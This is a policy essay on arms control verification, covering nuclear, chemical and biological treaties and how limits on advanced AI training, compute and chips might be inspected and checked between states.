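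Human control is easier to define for nuclear weapons than for drones, because decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and belong to very few people. But the statement does not address how far AI may be involved in detecting attacks or recommending a response. A president who has six minutes to respond to a warning, and sees only what an AI system has selected, keeps formal control but may have little real choice.

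Checking the promise would be extremely difficult. The evidence lies in software, launch procedures and communication links, which nuclear states guard closely because an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. For example, Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s, could pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack had destroyed the leadership. Accounts by people who worked on it generally say that officers in a bunker had to make the final decision, but for years Western observers could not tell whether it was fully automatic. Russia, which reportedly still maintains the system, was not part of the Lima statement.

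## How past arms treaties were checked

Inspections that can show whether a state is keeping a treaty may also show its rivals where it is weak. Nuclear states worry about this with their launch systems, and governments have worried about it with many other weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state with that fear could ask for inspections. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why the other state so often refuses them, even when it has nothing forbidden to hide.

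### Enough inspection, but not too much

In their model, state B could build a weapon, and state A could respond by attacking or by arming as well. Arming and fighting use up resources, so both states can gain from a deal in which B does not arm and A makes concessions in return. Let *m* be the probability that A detects a secret attempt by B to arm in a given period. A already monitors B to some extent with spies and satellites, and B can raise *m* by admitting inspectors.

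The monitoring must be good enough to deter B from cheating. Let *a* be the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within the period, *c* the cost of the effort, and *G* what B gains from having the weapon compared with being caught and punished. Let *S* be the benefit of the deal, which B loses if A finds out. A finds out if the effort succeeds, because B then reveals the weapon to bargain with it, or if the effort fails but A detects it. Leaving out the lower weight of future payoffs, B keeps the deal if

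[*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)]*S* ≥ *aG* − *c*.

If *a* is 0.2, *G* is 30, *c* is 1 and *S* is 10, the right-hand side is 5, and *m* must be at least 0.375.

The monitoring must also be safe for B. Let *E* be what A could get by using what its inspectors have learned to attack or arm. Let *X* be what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and let *V* be the total value of peace, which the two can share. If *E* + *X* is more than *V*, no division of *V* satisfies both, and one of them will break the deal. In the table, *V* is 100, *X* is 50, and *E* rises with the amount of inspection.

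| What inspections reveal | Lowest *m* that deters B | Highest *m* that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little of military use (*E* = 40 + 20*m*) | 0.375 | 0.5 | A deal is possible |
| A great deal (*E* = 40 + 40*m*) | 0.375 | 0.25 | No level of inspection works |

If A can reach 0.375 with its own spies and satellites, B need not admit inspectors, and a deal is possible in both rows. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting the weapon is, because A would immediately see B arming and be no worse off than without a deal. This holds only if A rarely mistakes innocent activity for cheating and can respond as quickly under a deal as it would without one.

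### Iraq and the conferences between the wars

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes under United Nations inspection. It had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. In captured recordings, Iraqi leaders discussed the danger that inspections posed to Saddam. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

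This trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s better than it explains the American decision to invade. Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the 2003 war would not have happened without it. Inspectors returned in November 2002, visited palaces and found no active programmes, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign agents could watch. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and France would not accept limits on them without inspections. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would find stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level". British ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.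 The talks on armies and air forces failed.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have worked, citing the Allied teams that supervised German disarmament after 1919. The teams found and destroyed a lot of equipment, but in the 1920s Germany began training pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes their cases important, but the spending cannot all be attributed to the trade-off, because rivals also had political reasons to arm.

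### Why some weapons are easier to check

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes that two properties matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high for battleships and low for uranium enrichment, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors may learn about many other weapons and products by visiting a drone factory, but they learn little about the rest of a country's defences from an enrichment plant.

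Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapon technologies and counted 29 episodes, because some of the technologies changed over time. The grid gives examples and the number of episodes in which states agreed on at least some limit.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreement in 2 of 2 episodes | Nuclear and chemical technology: 3 of 6 |
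| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft, artillery: 16 of 16 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970: 1 of 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". In this cell, states need close inspection to detect cheating, but such inspection would reveal too much other sensitive information. Their main example is the failed talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites would expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well.

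The counts support distinguishability more than integration as an explanation for whether states reach an agreement. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the military use was easy to recognise, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard to recognise. The victors of a war imposed three of the 18 agreements. Among the easily recognised technologies, wide use affected how states checked an agreement but not whether they reached one. The counts also include some very modest agreements, such as the ban on blinding lasers, which involves no inspections.

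More seriously, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put chemistry among the cases where inspection can work and biotechnology in the dead zone, which matches what happened to the two treaties. The grid is a useful guide to the difficulties negotiators will face, but it could not have predicted which of the two treaties would include inspections.

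### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads.

Eight years later the two countries agreed to limits that needed no inspectors. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, each side was to check the other by "national technical means", such as its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

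The 1972 SALT I interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellite images showed silos and missile submarines but not missiles stored in warehouses. The images also did not show how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement left warheads unlimited, and over the following years both countries put several on each missile without breaking it.

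Better satellites and a change in Soviet missiles both contributed to the success of 1972. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites, though American satellites were already photographing Soviet launch sites in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles. Early Soviet military missiles used the same rockets and launch sites as the space programme, but by the late 1960s they stood in underground silos that were clearly distinct from space launch sites. The freeze proposed in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, so inspection was not the only obstacle to it.

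Satellites could detect large violations. In 1983 the United States found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, which could move at night and hide from satellites, so American negotiators asked for inspections anywhere at any time. When officials in Washington then considered what Soviet inspectors could demand in return, they nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. It would also have let them see stealth aircraft and advanced radars.

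The final treaty allowed inspections of listed sites and permanent monitoring outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to a banned missile's. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that could tell the two missiles apart by measuring only the second stage through the closed container, without revealing much about the permitted missile. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

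The new equipment made openness less risky, but Soviet leaders also changed their minds about what they had to lose. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the armed forces, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe, "all that shame". The political leaders decided that this would embarrass the generals without endangering the country, and outvoted him. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

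The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons. It assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, so warhead totals were calculated by counting missiles. From 2011, its successor, New START, limited deployed warheads directly, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspections confirmed the numbers. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Each country could make 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both countries used all 18 in 2011 and had exchanged over 2,300 notifications about their weapons by early 2012.

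If inspectors choose missiles at random, a few visits are likely to expose widespread cheating. Suppose a state puts extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors count the warheads on ten missiles a year. They have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation in the first year, and about an 88 per cent chance within two years. A state that cheats on only one missile in a hundred has about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in a year, but it gains much less.

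### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover an industry with thousands of plants, many of whose products have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Negotiators could not ban such chemicals, so they sorted the dangerous ones into three lists according to their risk and their civilian uses. Governments must declare plants that make or use more than set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a selection of them. Before the pandemic, it inspected 241 a year.

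The chemical industry pressed for rules to protect its trade secrets. Inspectors may test samples with equipment set to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, much as the scanner at Votkinsk measured only one part of a missile. Companies can cover unrelated papers and machinery.

Military sites were harder to open to inspectors. In 1984 the US Defense Department wanted the draft chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors free access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed this because the United States could not accept such access itself. Under the final text, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, though the host may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, partly for fear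 of facing one in return.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the large stockpiles they declared, under OPCW supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023. The convention is much better suited to preventing an army from preparing for a gas war than to finding small hidden stocks. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, but six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok. A few grams are enough for a murder, and factory inspections are unlikely to find such a small amount.

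### The secret Soviet biological programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. The United States then destroyed its stocks without waiting for other countries to do the same. Nixon's advisers had concluded that these weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the country's nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. They also did not want to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy.

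The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and banned developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. It had no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms because it had already given up the weapons and thought it would lose little if others cheated.

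The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it, then expanded its own weapons programme. From about 1973, Biopreparat, officially a maker of medicines and vaccines, ran laboratories and factories for the military. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick.

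In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, but the Soviet explanation convinced some Western scientists, and nobody could visit the plant to check. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had doubted the American view, led a team to the city in the 1990s. The team mapped where the victims had been on one day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

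The programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. The American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. The hosts had cleaned up and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors saw explosive test chambers and far more production capacity than vaccines required. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed and ordered its end. Russia agreed that year to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories, so outsiders cannot be sure how completely the programme stopped.

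### Would inspections have prevented it?

The 1991 visits suggest that inspectors could have detected a programme as large as Biopreparat. About sixteen years passed between its founding and Pasechnik's defection, and such a long delay in detection makes cheating attractive even to a government that plans for the long term. Regular inspections might have shortened the delay to a few years, or forced the Soviet Union to keep its programme much smaller.

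Iraq shows that detection can take years even when inspectors have strong powers. UN inspectors began work there in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until July 1995, after the inspectors had traced its large imports of material for growing bacteria. Much more came out after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month.

Detection alone would not have been enough to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, and the programme kept growing. The Soviet veto made the treaty's complaint procedure ineffective, and the United States could not threaten to retaliate in kind because it no longer had biological weapons. It could have used trade or other arms talks as leverage, but stronger evidence would have made that easier.

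The Soviet Union also rejected intrusive inspections on its territory in every arms negotiation of the period. If other states had demanded them in 1972, there would probably have been no convention, and the Soviet programme would have gone ahead legally. Inspections would most likely have exposed the programme sooner, but leaders planning such a programme had strong reason to refuse them.

The United States later resisted inspections too, and the convention still has no inspectors. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, Washington opposed stronger checks in 1991 mainly to protect its own biological defence work. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that the inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets and fail to catch cheats.

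### Well-checked treaties also end

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences, although Russia was complying. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after five years in which the United States accused Russia of testing and then fielding a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this. Regular INF inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American intelligence found the missile without them. The United States also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

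Critics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argue that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States complained for years about Russia's INF missile before withdrawing from the treaty, which gives their argument some support. But the withdrawal did not remove the missile, and it freed both countries to build more.

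New START had better inspections than either of those treaties. The United States and Russia paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it had invaded Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending the required data. The State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russian compliance. A state can therefore stop inspections when relations become bad enough.

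New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months.

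Governments no longer agreed on what they wanted from a treaty, although inspectors still had ways to count warheads. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers had used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared those challenges could lead to war. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise puts willingness to negotiate before the technical problem of enforcement.

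On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives that gap as one reason China is reluctant to accept limits, and better inspections would not close it.

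## Whether limits on advanced AI could be checked

AI models are harder for inspectors to count than warheads because a model is a file that is easy to copy. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore focus on compute, because the specialised chips that train and run large models are expensive, bulky in large numbers and hard to make. Inspectors would have to observe different things depending on what the agreement limits.

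| Possible limit | What inspectors would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | How much computing each large group of chips does, and whether it is training a model |
| Stocks of AI chips | Where the chips are and who owns them |
| Particular uses, such as choosing targets | Which software a weapon runs, or what users ask a model to do |
| Automated AI research | What AI agents inside the leading companies are working on |

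### Draft agreements

The most detailed draft treaty is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. The United States and China would each have a veto over decisions.

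*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set limits, and the highest limit bans only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote these designs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that any verification design must check whether developers have described their work accurately, whether that work follows the rules, whether known data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether undeclared data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever these checks are weakest.

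Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If each layer had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have a 95 per cent chance. But undeclared chips would have no taps or sensors attached, and their security features would not report them. That would leave the three layers that rely on people, which together would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

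### Chip records

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Under the scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), every chip would carry a unique identifier, and states would report where their chips were.

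Such records reveal the amount and location of a country's compute, but not how its models work. An enemy could use the records to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Part of this work can already be done from public sources. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A treaty would also need an official register, inspectors at the factories and a way to spot swapped chips. Cloud companies, which rent out their chips, would have to report how much compute each customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for this, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of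 chips. A customer could still stay under a limit by renting from several companies, unless the companies compared records.

### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place next to such a small building. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s has the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

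Civilian researchers already look for hidden data centres by combining images of cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. A government hiding a site would not publish its permits, so spy agencies would have to find other clues. Electricity records can help if the local utility cooperates. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines.

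### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies to learn what the chips are being used for. The inspectors would read internal messages, code and computing logs, question employees and walk through the data centres. They would need no new technology, because most of these companies already keep detailed records of their work.

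The most promising way to check a limit on automated AI research is to have inspectors examine the largest computing jobs, limit how long AI agents work without a human, and cap the compute a company uses to run its own models. No device can yet detect whether an agent writing code is fixing a website or designing its successor.

The drawback is that each country would show its rival nearly everything, a trade-off that has blocked many past agreements. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies already lose their secrets through departing staff, spies and hackers. That may be true, but a rival that has to steal secrets gets them late and incomplete. The commentary also compares the inspectors it proposes to those who counted nuclear warheads, but the warhead inspectors learned far fewer of their rival's secrets.

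### Devices that watch the chips

Engineers hope that machines can confirm compliance while revealing much less than human inspectors would. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack the current versions of these features, and China may not trust features that an American company designed.

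Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems, because both sides could examine them and fit them to existing machines. Network taps would record the data that passes between chips, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for one. Power meters are more developed, and they can detect training because it makes many chips work in step, which leaves a pattern in a data centre's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter detected within a day most training runs that were disguised as ordinary use. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven, but it needed 93 per cent more compute. A month-long run would take almost two months on the same chips, and the meter would keep collecting evidence during that time.

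These results are encouraging but come from research settings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it, but that nobody has systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from a single Nvidia H200, while a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips.

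### Checks on declared training runs

A developer could also prove how it trained a model by handing over its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the parts, repeating 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The inspectors could do this on a small, sealed group of computers that both sides had examined, and release only the verdict.

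Researchers still have to build those trusted computers and learn to recognise records designed to pass the test. Repeating a declared run would not reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors would also have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done over the same period.

Governments in a hurry might use cruder methods. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists unplugging cables between racks of chips, limiting the speed of their connections and regularly wiping their memory. Training across many racks depends on fast connections and saved progress much more than answering users' questions does. The essay's author knew of no demonstration in which such methods worked as well as they would need to.

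### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can expose any kind of violation, and neither needs new technology. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. If 500 people know about a site and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 39 per cent. With 50 people, it is 5 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands and stayed largely hidden for about sixteen years, so each person's chance of revealing a secret can be far lower in a police state.

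### A hidden training run

A state would need roughly 1,000 H100 chips to finish a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at an undeclared site, if the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that, it performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the run would take about 29,000 chip-days. Each chip would use an estimated 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including supporting equipment.

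| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for one month | Power (megawatts) | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1–1.5 | Looks like many ordinary buildings |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10–15 | Near the lower limit for satellites |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 100–150 | Hard to hide, though not impossible |
| 10²⁷ | 1 million | 1,000–1,500 | Needs about as many chips as are missing worldwide |

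The last row uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rough guess that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. The amount of work chips can do with the same power grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a site built with newer chips would be smaller and harder to see.

The best chance to find a large site comes before training starts. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Suppose a state takes 18 months to build a 100,000-chip site, and rivals have a 10 per cent chance of spotting it each month. Rivals would take ten months on average to find it, much longer than the training run, but the state would have only about a 14 per cent chance of finishing both the building and the run unseen. If the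 state put 1,000 chips in an existing warehouse within two months, and the monthly chance of discovery was 2 per cent, it would have a 94 per cent chance of finishing unseen. These monthly chances are guesses, and the real ones depend on what spy agencies can do.

A state could try to hide the larger site better. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether 100,000 H100s could run on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have an interruption about every half hour. Teague and colleagues consider mines and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places because technicians can reach the machines, though those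 technicians would also be potential whistleblowers.

A state could cheat faster in the open. If it had 100,000 chips in a monitored data centre, it could expel the inspectors and finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Other states would know immediately but would have only that month to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they chose to keep existing AI services available.

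### Smaller runs become sufficient

Limits on the size of training runs weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, even if the chips did not improve. By then, the work could be done in a building that could be mistaken for a supermarket, whereas today it needs a site that is hard to hide.

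Today, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of such progress, they could match that run's result in about three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research. It would limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods and have officials interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that a secret research group would probably want to do its final training in large monitored data centres, which would give inspectors a chance to notice unfamiliar methods.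 But the group could try to disguise the work, and interviews will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit on compute or capability to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what everyone will later be able to build. This aim is more realistic than a permanent ban, but it helps only against dangers for which a defence exists.

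### From training to use

Limits on training also don't cover how a model is used once it is finished. A developer can get better results from the same model by giving it more time on each problem or by running thousands of copies. As Lamberth and Scharre explain, using a model takes far less compute than training it, so restricting chips is a poor way to control a model once copies have spread. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before anyone produces a model that is dangerous to run, because checking every use would be much more intrusive. It may already be too late to do this for models that can help with cyberattacks.

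Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of AI development, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing can go into producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. A power meter that detects training from chips working in step might miss part of this work. Inspectors could read the task lists and scores, so checking limits on this kind of training depends heavily on access to the company.

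### Military software

Weapons pose a different problem, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous, and an army can change its software after they leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest monitoring the software continuously, but then a routine update on the eve of a conflict might look like a violation. Engineers could instead build the permitted functions into hardware that is difficult to change.

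An agreement could also limit something visible. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, as some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Ukraine and Russia depend on such drones, so they would lose much more from this ban than from a ban on autonomy alone. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels, since sailors can observe that behavior directly. Neither approach works for AI that advises commanders or helps control nuclear weapons, because an outsider cannot see it operate.

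### What could be checked soon

Limits on new chips and very large data centres could probably be checked within a few years, mainly with factory records, satellites and ordinary inspections, but millions of existing chips would still need to be found or matched to their owners. Training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more at known sites could also be checked soon if governments admitted inspectors, and power meters might later reduce the number of inspectors needed. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much harder to check, because even a site with 1,000 chips is easy to hide. Limits on automated research can be checked only in companies that open their internal records, and limits on military software or on models that have already spread mostly cannot be checked.

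Inspectors only need to catch enough violations to deter cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments also agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as a sudden rise in compute or in the share of research that AI does by itself. Satellites and chip records could reveal some large increases in compute, but only someone inside a company could measure how much of its research was done by AI.

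In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes develop the technology together. Much of that work could begin before any agreement, since power meters, network taps and trusted computers all need testing by people trying to defeat them.

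## Agreements when one side is ahead

Even if inspectors could check a limit on AI, unequal rivals would still have to agree on where to set it. A common claim is that states limit a critical weapon only at parity, when they are roughly equal in the capability to be limited. China Books Review's *Before parity* applies this to AI, arguing from nuclear history that a credible conversation about control will be impossible until China's capabilities are comparable to America's.

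A state that stops while it is ahead gives up an advantage it has already worked to gain, and it may also lose its lead if its rival cheats. The state that is behind fears that a freeze would keep it in second place permanently.

Two states can still reach a deal when one is ahead. Suppose two rivals compete for 100 units of influence, and each state's share depends on its share of the weapon. A race could change the shares, but each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units in money and danger. A state accepts a fixed division that gives it at least as much influence as it expects from racing, minus those 10 units.

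| What the rivals expect from a race | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest share the follower lets the leader have | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the leader to end with 70 | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| The leader expects to end with 80, the follower expects it to end with 50 | 70 | 60 | No |
| The same, but racing costs each side 20 | 60 | 70 | Yes |

In the first row, the rivals can settle on an unequal division because they agree about who would win. They cannot agree on a division in the second row because the leader expects to extend its lead and the follower expects to catch up. Parity still helps, since governments can easily defend equal numbers at home. The calculation assumes that the rivals can divide what they are competing for, and that neither will break the deal once its prospects improve.

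### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best evidence against the parity claim. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy "second to none", and Japan planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. The American, Japanese and British governments were all short of money. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 500,000 tons each of these large warships and Japan 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

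Japan's navy had insisted on 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, slightly too weak to attack, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was enough. Senior officers in Tokyo nevertheless let their delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accept 60 per cent. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow 2022), they reasoned that Japan could not match American shipbuilding and that a failed conference would intensify the arms race. American codebreakers had already learned the lowest ratio that Japan would accept, according to a U.S. Army history.

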